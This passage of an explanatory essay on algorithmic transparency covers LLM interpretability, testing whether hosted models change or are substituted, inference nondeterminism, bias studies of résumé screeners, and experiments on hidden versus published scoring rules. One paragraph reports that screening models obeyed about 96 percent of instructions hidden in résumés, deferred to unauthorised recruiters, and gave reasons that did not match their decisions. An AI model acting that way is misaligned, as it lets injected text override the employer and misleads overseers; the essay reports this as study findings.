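Researchers soon disputed what these results mean. *Can an LLM Actually Reason* tested a model that could not run code or try out the network it was reading, and concluded that the model used "local arithmetic plus priors" and did not trace how information flows through the weights. It also warns that a model may find edits that improve a test score by trial and error, without understanding the network. But *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that leading models can turn programs into weights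 and read a network's input layers. *WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests designed to rule out trial and error, found that models could write small working control networks from scratch but still lacked the precision to repair large ones without damaging them. The ability seems real, but nobody has yet used it to explain how a model as large as those employers use reaches its judgments.

### Is the same model still answering?

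If nobody can explain the screener, the hospital has to rely on tests, and those are useful only as long as the model stays the same. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) showed early on that a model's performance can change within months. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 percent in March 2023 to 51 percent in June, little better than chance, while the older GPT-3.5 became much better at the same task. SCHUFA at least announced that it was replacing its credit score, whereas OpenAI's customers were using a service with the same name and had no clear account of when or how it had changed.

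Providers now typically let customers choose a fixed version of a model. But *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that they may still change the software or hardware that runs it, or modify the model itself, for instance to block a new form of misuse. Some changes are accidental. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's systems degraded Claude's answers and went unnoticed for weeks, although at the peak they affected 16 percent of requests to one model. A firm that rents out someone else's model may also save money through quantisation, which means rounding the weights to fewer digits.

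In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a way to check whether a service runs the open-weight model it advertises. The tester runs the published weights to collect a set of reference answers, then sends the same prompts to the service. Finding that two answers differ proves nothing, since a model that draws tokens at random will often give different answers to the same prompt. The test therefore asks whether answers from the two sources differ more from each other than answers from the same source do. It counts the positions at which two answers have the same token and calculates

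distance = average matches among reference answers + average matches among the service's answers − 2 × average matches between the two sets

Suppose the answers are 50 tokens long. On average, two reference answers match at 12 positions, two of the service's answers match at 14, and a reference answer and a service answer match at 9. The distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8. If both sets came from the same model, the distance should be close to zero. To find out how large it could get by chance, the researchers drew both sets from the reference model many times and calculated the distance each time.

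They first tried the test on models they had altered themselves, using 25 prompts and ten answers to each. It detected quantisation and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern that marks a text as machine-written) with a median success rate of 77.4 percent. They then tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of one Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5, a different company's model. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

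A service that fails the test isn't necessarily worse. On a programming task, the distance between two services was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy. But the hospital would know that results from the published Llama weights may not apply to the service it is paying for.

### Cheaper and harder tests

This test needs reference answers, which outsiders can't produce for a hosted model with secret weights, but they can compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this with very few questions, using "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely. When the service always picks the most likely token, such a prompt sometimes gets one answer and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change in the weights usually breaks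 the tie, after which only one of the answers appears.

Chauvin and colleagues watched 53 services for 23 days, sending each one up to five border inputs three times a day, and found lasting changes in eight. One was a service from Together AI, whose public change log confirms that it had redirected requests for Mistral-7B to a different model with about twice as many weights. Checking a service every hour would cost an average of 52 cents a year. The test can't be used on every service, because they found border inputs for only 78 percent of the 131 they searched. It also shows only that something changed, so the hospital would have to repeat its own tests to find out whether the screener had got worse. The applicants most likely to notice a change are those for whom yes and no are nearly tied, because their applications are like border inputs.

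Monitoring can be more precise if a service reports the probabilities behind its answers. *Log Probability Tracking* describes a method that uses these probabilities to detect a single step of further training. But only 23 percent of the services accessible to the study through OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, returned the probabilities.

Deliberate substitution can be harder to prove. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models. The models one reseller sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers statistically different from those of the official models. A reseller that passes the test may still be substituting models, since the test covers only the questions asked. *API-TAIL* (2026) deals with providers that send only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. Honest providers also use undisclosed settings that shift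 all their answers slightly, so its test looks for individual answers that the advertised model would hardly ever give. *KBF* (2026) identifies a model by the limits of its knowledge.

### One set of weights, eighty answers

Results can vary even when the model has not changed. Some of this variation is intentional, because the program may draw tokens at random. But answers still vary when the program always picks the most likely token, which should give the same result every time.

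In September 2025 Horace He and the American company Thinking Machines Lab published an experiment in which they ran the same query 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs, as Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports. The differences begin with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 after each addition, so the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

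This doesn't explain why the order would change from one run to the next. A common theory was that a chip's many processors finish in an unpredictable order. In passages quoted by Willison (2025), He and colleagues rejected this because a typical run of a language model hardly ever uses the kind of addition for which that order matters. They found that the main cause is the varying number of requests from other customers. To save time, a server processes several requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the program splits up its sums. When the batch size changes, the totals change very slightly. This is usually harmless, but if two tokens are nearly tied, the model may pick a different one, and the rest of the answer then continues from that word.

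An applicant's score could therefore depend on how many strangers were using the same service at that moment. The remedy is to make the program add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 outputs were identical. Thinking Machines published the code, so a hospital that runs an open-weight model itself could use it, but only the provider can make the change to a hosted model. Fixing the order also makes the program slower. Morph, which sells AI tools for editing code, puts the slowdown at about 34 percent.

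### What tests of résumé screeners have found

A screener that always gives the same output for the same résumé could still make the same bad judgment every time. Several studies from 2026 therefore test whether changing one detail of a résumé changes the result.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen models 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for real American job advertisements. The two applicants in a pair differed only in their names, one typical of white Americans and the other of Black Americans. The model had to say yes or no to a phone interview for each applicant. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, said yes to only the white applicant in 953 pairs and to only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of 510 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points. All the models from 2024 or later showed either no clear gap or one in favour of Black applicants, which reached 3.01 points with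 Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the later models also favoured women, while GPT-3.5 had favoured men. An employer who moved to a newer model could have reversed the direction of the bias without knowing it.

A small average gap can hide a larger number of changed decisions. Llama-3.1-8B treated the two applicants differently in 3,643 pairs, or 15 percent, but many of these differences cancelled out in the average. The names may not have caused all of them. Gao, Jiang and Yan assumed that a model set to choose the most likely token always gives the same answer to the same prompt, but the Thinking Machines experiment suggests that this may not be true on the hosted services they used. Asking about each applicant twice would have shown how many answers change when the prompt stays the same.

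Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a gap in the other direction when they asked models about pay. They made twelve versions of 2,484 résumés, with the same work history, education and skills but different signs of gender and ethnic background. Five models estimated a salary for each, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior personnel expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent. Part of the gap is explained by wording, since the male versions used words such as "decisive" where the female ones used words such as "empathetic". When the wording was the same, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four models tested in the recruiter role, but in only one of the four in the senior expert role.

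These results don't necessarily contradict each other, because the studies used different models, résumés and questions. A model might well favour women for interviews and men for pay. An employer who tested only one of these decisions would miss the bias in the other.

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested different ways of asking four models to judge 210 résumés for 14 jobs. They found little or no bias linked to names. But when a model had to choose between two applicants, its choice depended significantly on which résumé came first. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than a pass or fail. The hospital would therefore do better to ask for scores, or to compare each pair in both orders and treat a changed answer as a tie.

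The models were also easy to game. Without safeguards, they obeyed about 96 percent of the instructions that Roy and colleagues had hidden in résumés. Telling the models clearly which text was a résumé and who was allowed to change the rules reduced this to below 6 percent. With the same precautions, the models complied with recruiters who had no permission to make exceptions 1 percent of the time, down from about 65 percent. Roy and colleagues also found that the models' decisions often didn't match their stated reasons.

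### What open weights let an outsider test

An outsider can also run most of these experiments on a hosted model, because the experiments need only inputs and outputs. Open weights allow some further tests and make others easier to repeat.

| Test | Open-weight model | Hosted model with secret weights |
|---|---|---|
| Change a name or the order of two résumés | Yes | Yes, as long as the provider allows it |
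| Repeat the test on the same version years later | Yes, with a saved copy | Only if the provider still offers that version and hasn't altered it |
| Get identical output from identical queries | Yes, with suitable software | Only if the provider installs such software |
| See how close a "no" was to a "yes" | Yes, from the exact probabilities | Only if the service reports them |
| Check that a service runs the stated model | Yes, by comparing it with the published weights | Only against official or earlier answers |
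| Suppress an internal feature and see whether the score changes | Yes, though finding the feature is hard | Only the provider can |

Open weights also make it easier to compare two screeners. An outsider can run both on the same résumés under the same conditions, which rules out server load and hidden updates as causes of any difference. Tracing the difference to its cause inside the models is much harder. A single extra term explained the difference between the two loan rules, but nobody can yet compare the weights of two language models and find out why a nurse scored 71 with the first and 58 with the second.

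A rejected applicant may not benefit from any of this. The score also depends on the hospital's job description, cutoff and instructions to the model, none of which come with the weights. Roy and colleagues therefore recommend auditing the whole configured system, not only the model. Applicants may not know which model scored their résumé. In June 2026, according to Gao, Jiang and Yan, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software many large American employers use, must face a class action alleging discrimination by race, sex and age.

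### Accuracy or explanation?

Some people think that a thorough test matters more than an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, because experience had shown that it worked. Suppose a published points rule picks twenty nurses for interview, ten of whom would do the job well, and a language model picks twenty, of whom fourteen would. If the hospital insisted on the points rule, four fewer good nurses would get an interview and patients would miss out on some better care. It would be hard to justify this to those nurses and patients on the grounds that the hospital can explain how the rule chooses.

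The usual alternative to a model is a recruiter, whose judgment nobody can inspect either. Keita and colleagues cite a field experiment with more than 83,000 applications in which distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply from an employer by 2.1 percentage points. Researchers can test a model on thousands of matched résumés in an afternoon, which they can't do with a recruiter. Asking for explanations could even make things worse if people accept the model's own account, as the example of 36 + 59 suggests.

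But a test covers only what somebody thought to test. A screener could pass every check on names and still prefer whichever résumé came first, or obey an instruction hidden in one. Someone who understood its mechanism might have foreseen both faults. The comparison with aspirin also fails for hosted models, because they can change after testing. And a good average doesn't help a nurse whose licence the model overlooked, since she needs to know what went wrong in her own case. Lindsey and colleagues similarly argue that if doctors could see a model's reasoning, they could combine it with their own and trust the model less when they should. They add that their tools are not yet good enough for anyone to rely on a model's medical answers without an expert.

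Hiring involves a trade-off only if the unexplained system is more accurate, and somebody has to show that first. COMPAS predicted no better than a rule with two factors. None of the three hiring studies measured whether the applicants a model preferred would have done the job better. An employer would also find this hard to measure because, like a lender, it never sees how the people it rejected would have done.

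The hospital could also split the task. In one format that Roy and colleagues tested, the model assesses each required qualification separately, and they note that an automated rule could then combine the assessments. The model might record whether a résumé shows a nursing licence and how many years the applicant has worked on a ward, and the hospital would add up published points for each. An applicant could then correct a wrong entry and recalculate the total, even though nobody could explain how the model had misread the résumé. This rule would miss any strengths that aren't on the list. To find out how much that matters, the hospital could score the same applicants both ways and have experienced nurses judge those on whom the two methods disagree, without showing the nurses either score.

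## Experiments on hidden and published decision rules

Organisations that keep the weights in their decision rules secret often argue that people would game a published rule until it no longer predicted much. If a hospital published the points system it uses to choose nurses, for example, applicants could work out what to put on their résumés. Supporters of publication reply that nobody can reasonably trust a rule they aren't allowed to see. Researchers have tested both arguments, sometimes with real money and sometimes with simulated applicants.

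### A phone app that paid people to look rich

Many Kenyans borrow small sums through apps that judge applicants by how they use their phones. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, run when about 27 percent of Kenyan adults had such a loan. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so their app instead paid people according to whether they seemed to have a certain characteristic, such as a high income. The researchers could check the app's guesses against a survey that participants had answered when they joined.

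In some weeks the app paid everyone the same, whatever they did. From these weeks the researchers worked out how phone use normally relates to income, and a standard statistical method gave them this rule:

payment = 301 + 0.625 × calls made − 0.395 × texts sent + 0.065 × texts received

The amounts are in Kenyan shillings, of which 100 were worth about a dollar.

In the last stage, the experiment randomly assigned each participant, each week, to a hidden or a disclosed rule. With a hidden rule, participants learned only that they could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were high earners. With a disclosed rule, they also saw the formula in plain words and a calculator with sliders. The 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* quotes one message, whose formula starts at 200 shillings, subtracts 1 for every ten texts sent and adds 5 for every ten calls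 made. In other weeks, the app guessed a different characteristic, such as intelligence or marital status.

People who couldn't see the rule often guessed wrong about what it rewarded. When they tried to look like high earners, they made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, though neither change was statistically significant. Across all the characteristics, 38.5 percent of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction when the rules were hidden, and 75.4 percent did when they were disclosed.

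The researchers then calculated the typical gap between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them, given their real characteristics. They did this for the standard rules and for rules that they had adjusted to allow for gaming:

| | Typical error, rule hidden | Typical error, rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rules | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Adjusted rules | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure raised the error of the standard rules by 23 percent. Switching from hidden standard rules to disclosed adjusted ones would have raised an organisation's error by only 9.3 percent. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, also reported 23 percent for the first figure but about 8 percent for the second.

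### How the adjusted rules allowed for gaming

To adjust the rules, the researchers needed to know how hard each behaviour is to change, so they paid people for one behaviour at a time, for example 12 shillings for every incoming call. Each cent offered had 49 times as strong an effect on the number of texts sent as on the number of people called during working hours.

They assumed that each further change costs a person more effort than the one before. Someone who can see the rule will then keep going until the next text or call is no longer worth the trouble, which gives a simple formula:

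change in behaviour = weight in the rule ÷ cost of changing the behaviour

The estimated cost was 0.035 for texts sent and 0.48 for calls made. Under the standard income rule, a typical person would be expected to send about 11 fewer texts a week (0.395 ÷ 0.035) but make only one more call. The adjusted rule shrinks the weight on texts sent from −0.395 to −0.107, so the same person would be expected to send only about three fewer. It also replaces texts received with evening texts, which are somewhat harder to manipulate, and leaves the weight on calls almost unchanged.

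Gaming does damage because people differ in how easily they can do it. The researchers estimate that someone near the top of the range for gaming ability finds it twice as easy to change their phone use as someone near the bottom, so under a disclosed rule the app partly measures skill at gaming. If everybody just sent eleven fewer texts, the app could correct for this by lowering all payments by the same amount.

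Two simpler remedies did worse than the adjustment in the researchers' simulations. One was to drop every behaviour that people can easily change, which also throws away useful information. The other was to retrain the rule on recent data, as lenders often do, so that the weights follow people's new habits. After four rounds, retraining worked about as well as the adjustment, but its performance then declined, and for the intelligence rule it eventually fell below its starting level.

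The experiment is good evidence that people will game a published rule when the factors are easy to change, but weaker evidence about how much accuracy a real lender would lose. The phone data explained less than 3 percent of the differences in income, and the typical error was about as large as the average payment, so there was little accuracy to lose. For the income rule alone, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the standard and adjusted versions when both were disclosed.

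The experiment also kept its hidden rules secret in a way that a lender can't, because nobody who had seen the rule for a characteristic later got a hidden challenge for the same one. Outside the experiment, secret rules can leak. The paper retells a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's decisions for several months, worked out its algorithm, took $30,000 in a day and vanished. The loss from disclosure may therefore be smaller than 9.3 percent for a lender whose rule applicants can already partly guess.

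### What a wrong guess costs

A hidden rule can also lead honest applicants astray. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, compare two error rates for the same rule. In one case applicants can see the rule and adjust their data to it. In the other they see only some past decisions, guess the rule from those, and adjust to their guess. The difference is the price of opacity:

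price of opacity = error rate with applicants guessing − error rate with the rule published

If the price is positive, secrecy makes the decisions less accurate.

Suppose the imaginary bank wants to lend to everyone whose honest score is at least 40, but knows that any applicant can cheaply add up to ten points without becoming a better risk. It therefore raises its threshold to 50. If it publishes the threshold, everyone with an honest score of 40 or more can reach it and nobody else can. If it doesn't, the outcome depends on what applicants believe:

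| Honest score | Threshold of 50 published | Hidden, and applicants guess 45 | Hidden, and applicants guess 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Can't reach 50, no loan | Raises score to 45, no loan | Can't reach 55, no loan |
| 40 | Raises score to 50, gets the loan | Raises score to 45, no loan | Gives up, no loan |
| 45 | Raises score to 50, gets the loan | Sees no need to do anything, no loan | Raises score to 55, gets the loan |
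| 50 | Gets the loan | Gets the loan | Raises score needlessly, gets the loan |

Suppose that ten of every hundred applicants have an honest score of 40 and another ten have 45. With the threshold published, the bank makes no mistakes. If applicants guess that the threshold is 45, the bank turns away twenty good customers, so the price of opacity is 20 percentage points. If they guess 55, the price is 10 points. The guess of 45 is wrong only about people who score exactly 45, a tenth of the applicants, but twice that many are refused a loan because those with 40 aim for the wrong score.

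Ghalme and colleagues prove a general condition under which hiding a decision rule must lead to more mistakes. In their model, hiding the bank's rule changes the result only for applicants who would have got a loan under the published rule and are now refused. Refusing those who would have repaid is a new mistake, while refusing those who would not have repaid corrects an old one. The corrections can't outnumber the published rule's mistakes. If that rule misjudges 5 percent of applicants, and more than 10 percent lose their loan because of secrecy, at most 5 percent can be corrections, so the new mistakes must outnumber them.

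Ghalme and colleagues tested this on 20,222 loan records from Prosper, an American website where people lend to each other. They used six factors that borrowers can influence, such as the number of credit inquiries and how much of their card limit they use, and simulated how applicants would change them. When each applicant had seen only a few past decisions, the hidden rule was about nine percentage points less accurate than the published one, and roughly half of the creditworthy applicants who would have got a loan under the published rule were refused. When each had seen 4,096 decisions, far more than anyone is likely to collect from friends, the gap in accuracy was still about four points.

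Prosper also has a social network, so the researchers could simulate what users would learn from their contacts. In the simulation, one user who would have got a loan with her original data misjudged what the lender was looking for, because all but one of her contacts had failed to get loans. She changed her data and lost the loan. People with few contacts generally did worse. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes related work by Bechavod and colleagues, who found that hidden rules can lead to unfair differences between groups if people see only the decisions about others like themselves.

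This is a serious objection to secrecy, but the comparison favours publication in one respect. The bank in the model raises its threshold because it expects applicants to know the rule, then hides the rule from them. If it kept the threshold at 40 and nobody gamed it, it would make no mistakes either. Ghalme and colleagues call their bank "optimistic" for this reason and acknowledge that the "price of opacity" can be negative. The applicants were also simulated, and the "right" decisions came from Prosper's own risk ratings, not from records of who repaid.

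The Kenya experiment provides a measure similar to the price of opacity, using real people. The adjusted rules had a typical error of $3.71 when hidden and $4.13 when disclosed, so the price was minus 42 cents, meaning that secrecy reduced the error. One likely reason for the different result is that the app had no threshold. A participant who made slightly too few calls earned slightly less, while an applicant who falls just short of a bank's threshold gets nothing. Participants with a hidden rule also had little to learn from. Secrecy probably does most harm where a threshold decides the result and applicants know enough to try gaming it but not enough to succeed, which is roughly the situation with a traditional credit score.

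### When everyone wears glasses

*Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gives another reason why a company might gain from publishing its rule. In the paper's mathematical model of hiring, an algorithm uses two kinds of factor. Some make a person better at the job, such as relevant training. Others are only more common among good workers, and Carnegie Mellon University's summary of the research, *Firm Managers May Benefit from Transparency in Machine-Learning Algorithms* (2022), gives wearing glasses as an example.

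While the employer's hiring rule is secret, good workers benefit from their glasses without knowing it, so they can get hired without much training. Once the employer publishes the rule, everyone wears glasses, and glasses no longer distinguish good workers from others. Good workers then have to take the training to stand out. The employer gets better-trained staff, and in some cases its predictions also become more accurate.

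The good applicants may be worse off, because they have to pay for training that they could previously skip. The result also depends on training being harder to get for weaker applicants than for stronger ones. If anyone could buy a certificate, it would soon be no more informative than the glasses. SCHUFA's published points reward both paying bills on time, which resembles the training, and timing applications well, which resembles the glasses.

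Wang and colleagues assume that employers and applicants work out the best response to each other, and nobody has tested their model with real job applicants the way the Kenya experiment tested its adjustment. The model does show that an organisation doesn't always lose when people game a factor. If publishing the rule makes a misleading factor useless, the organisation has a reason to rely on better ones.

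### Who can game a rule, and who benefits from saying so

The legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, define gaming narrowly as "socially undesirable strategic behavior" that gets people positive results they don't deserve. Under this definition, people who read a published rule are not gaming it if they pay off a debt to qualify for a loan or use the rule to avoid an unjustified refusal. Cofone and Strandburg had argued in a 2019 article that people have limited power to game even a fully transparent system, and that disclosure makes gaming likely only in certain circumstances.

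People can game a rule only if they can change a factor it uses, the decision is worth the effort or expense of doing so, and the change leaves their actual suitability the same. Texts in the Kenya experiment meet all three conditions. A defendant's earlier convictions in the Public Safety Assessment fail the first because the defendant can't change them. Job interviews assessed by software are harder to classify. *From Opacity to Transparency* suggests that telling candidates how the software works may reduce their stress but may also encourage them to present themselves deceptively. Under Cofone and Strandburg's definition, such deception is gaming, but better preparation for the job is not.

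In the 2026 article, Cofone and Strandburg regard the organisations that make the decisions, including some private companies, as agents of the public who may put their own interests first. A warning about gaming can be honest, but it also protects an organisation from discovery if it has built a biased or careless system. Their example is a program Amazon developed to screen CVs, which systematically disadvantaged women. They conclude that courts and regulators shouldn't accept such warnings at face value.

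A lender has this kind of incentive. When it refuses a good customer, it loses a modest profit, but the customer may lose a home. The lender might therefore tolerate many wrongful refusals and prefer that nobody count them.

Cofone and Strandburg propose that organisations publish their error rates first. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 30 percent of creditworthy women and 10 percent of creditworthy men. Nobody could use those two figures to game the rule, because they don't reveal any weights. But the difference would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, so the lender would have to justify the pattern or reveal more. Cofone and Strandburg don't see disclosure as all or nothing, so the lender might give the full details to an auditor and a shorter account to applicants.

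The proposal should work well for bail scores, because outsiders can count their mistakes from court records, as ProPublica did with COMPAS. It is harder to apply to loans, because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The lender would have to estimate the 30 and 10 percent in the example, or lend to some applicants it would normally refuse.

Their article is a legal argument and doesn't measure how often organisations exaggerate the risk. The experiment in Kenya shows that the risk can be real. It also suggests that a court could ask a company that raises the risk which factors people could change, how easily they could change them, and whether the company has tried a rule that gives those factors less weight.

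### What an explanation does to reported trust

Studies often ask people how much they trust a system, which is easier than finding out whether the system deserves that trust. In *How Much Information?* (2016), René Kizilcec reported an experiment with 103 students in an online course who graded each other's work. Software adjusted the grades to correct for biased graders. One group of students saw only their final grade. A second group also got an explanation of the adjustment, and a third got the explanation, their classmates' original grades and details of how the software had changed them.

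Students who got the grade they expected trusted the system about equally in all three groups. Those who got a lower grade than expected trusted it less if they had no explanation, or if they saw the original grades as well as the explanation. Those who got only the explanation did not lose trust. The result rests on few people, because the 103 students were divided into three groups and only some were disappointed. It is also unclear which of the disappointed students reacted correctly. If the software had treated a student's work unfairly, the original grades would have given that student a good reason for distrust.

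In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen tested the effect of access to an algorithm separately from that of an explanation of its decision. Participants read about a refused visa application or a suspicion of welfare fraud and rated how trustworthy the decision was. An explanation raised the ratings more than access did, though the effects differed between the two scenarios. The Court of Justice of the European Union made a similar distinction in its ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria. But the court wanted explanations to help people challenge decisions, and people who find a decision more trustworthy might be less likely to challenge it.

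### Do people notice a visible model's mistakes?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested what people do with a model they can see. Their four experiments had 3,800 participants in total, recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of flats on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a model, a simple formula that multiplied facts about each flat by weights and added up the results.

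The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some saw a model with two factors, floor area and the number of bathrooms, and others saw one with eight. Half of the people in each group saw the weights and half saw only the price the model predicted. A further group had no model. For each of twelve flats, participants guessed the model's prediction, saw the prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. With one exception, the researchers had chosen flats for which both models gave the same rounded price, so any differences in behaviour would come from how they presented the model.

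People who saw the weights of the two-factor model were best at guessing its prices, so they understood it better. They also reported more confidence in their model than people with the hidden eight-factor model did in theirs, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But they didn't follow it any more closely. On ordinary flats, participants would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model's price.

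The last two flats tested whether participants would notice a bad prediction. The models added $350,000 for every bathroom, so their price for a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high. People who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's price than people who couldn't, even though the $350,000 was on their screen. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices typical of the United States as a whole, found the same behaviour but not the earlier difference in reported confidence.

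The third experiment measured how far people move towards a model's advice. A thousand participants first priced all the flats on their own, then saw the model's prices and could revise their estimates. The researchers calculated

weight of advice = change in the person's estimate ÷ gap between the first estimate and the model's price

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a model price of $1,000,000 and moves to $900,000 gives the model's price a weight of 0.5. People gave about the same weight to the visible two-factor model as to the hidden eight-factor one. But people who could see the model's weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the model's weights had previously distracted people from the flat itself, and that pricing it first had made them look at it properly.

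The fourth experiment tested this idea by showing some participants a note that pointed out the unusual flats. Seeing the weights made almost no difference to how well these participants did, but without the note, those who could see the weights again did worse. The practical advice for a court or hospital would be to have staff form their own opinion before they see the score, and to flag cases unlike those the model learned from.

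The experiments make it doubtful that a judge or recruiter will catch a system's errors merely because its weights are on the screen, but they don't count against publishing weights as such. The participants received a flat fee and had no particular reason to look for mistakes, whereas a defence lawyer who recalculates a client's score has a strong one. Publication also helps even if only one person in a thousand checks the formula and tells everyone else about an error.

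In these experiments, participants' reported trust did not match their justified reliance, which means following a model when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. A company that had only surveyed participants in the first experiment would have concluded that showing the simple model's weights was a success.

### Do people understand human deciders any better?

People seldom demand to know how much weight a judge or recruiter gives each factor. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suspected that this is because people overestimate how well they understand other people's decisions. *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms* (Young, 2022) describes their studies. Online participants read about a human expert or an algorithm that had to judge a defendant's risk of reoffending, look for disease in an MRI scan, or choose whom to hire from video interviews.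 In all three cases, those who read about the human said they understood the process better than those who read about the algorithm did.

Other participants first had to explain how the expert or the algorithm would reach its decision. After trying, they rated their own understanding of both lower. Ratings for the human expert dropped more than those for the algorithm, and in some cases the gap between the two disappeared.

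Bonezzi and colleagues think people imagine how they would decide and assume that an expert does the same. Two further experiments support this. Participants who read that even non-experts can easily judge the risk of reoffending felt they understood the human expert better, but not the algorithm. Participants who thought about how they differ from a radiologist felt they understood the radiologist less, while thinking about how they differ from an algorithm had no such effect.

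The researchers argue that it may harm society to demand more transparency from accurate algorithms than from less accurate humans whom we only believe we understand. Young replies that much depends on whether the algorithms really are more accurate, and that clear evidence of this would do more to persuade a sceptical public. She also points out that people may have sensible reasons to trust experts without understanding them, because becoming a judge takes many years and much competition. A successful career is a kind of track record, although it doesn't show how often the judge was right.

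A judge can also answer questions and give reasons that a higher court can review, even if they are not quite why the judge ruled that way. Participants in Bonezzi's studies rated only how well they felt they understood a decision. A harder test would show people some of a judge's past rulings and ask them to predict the next ones, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did with the prices of flats.
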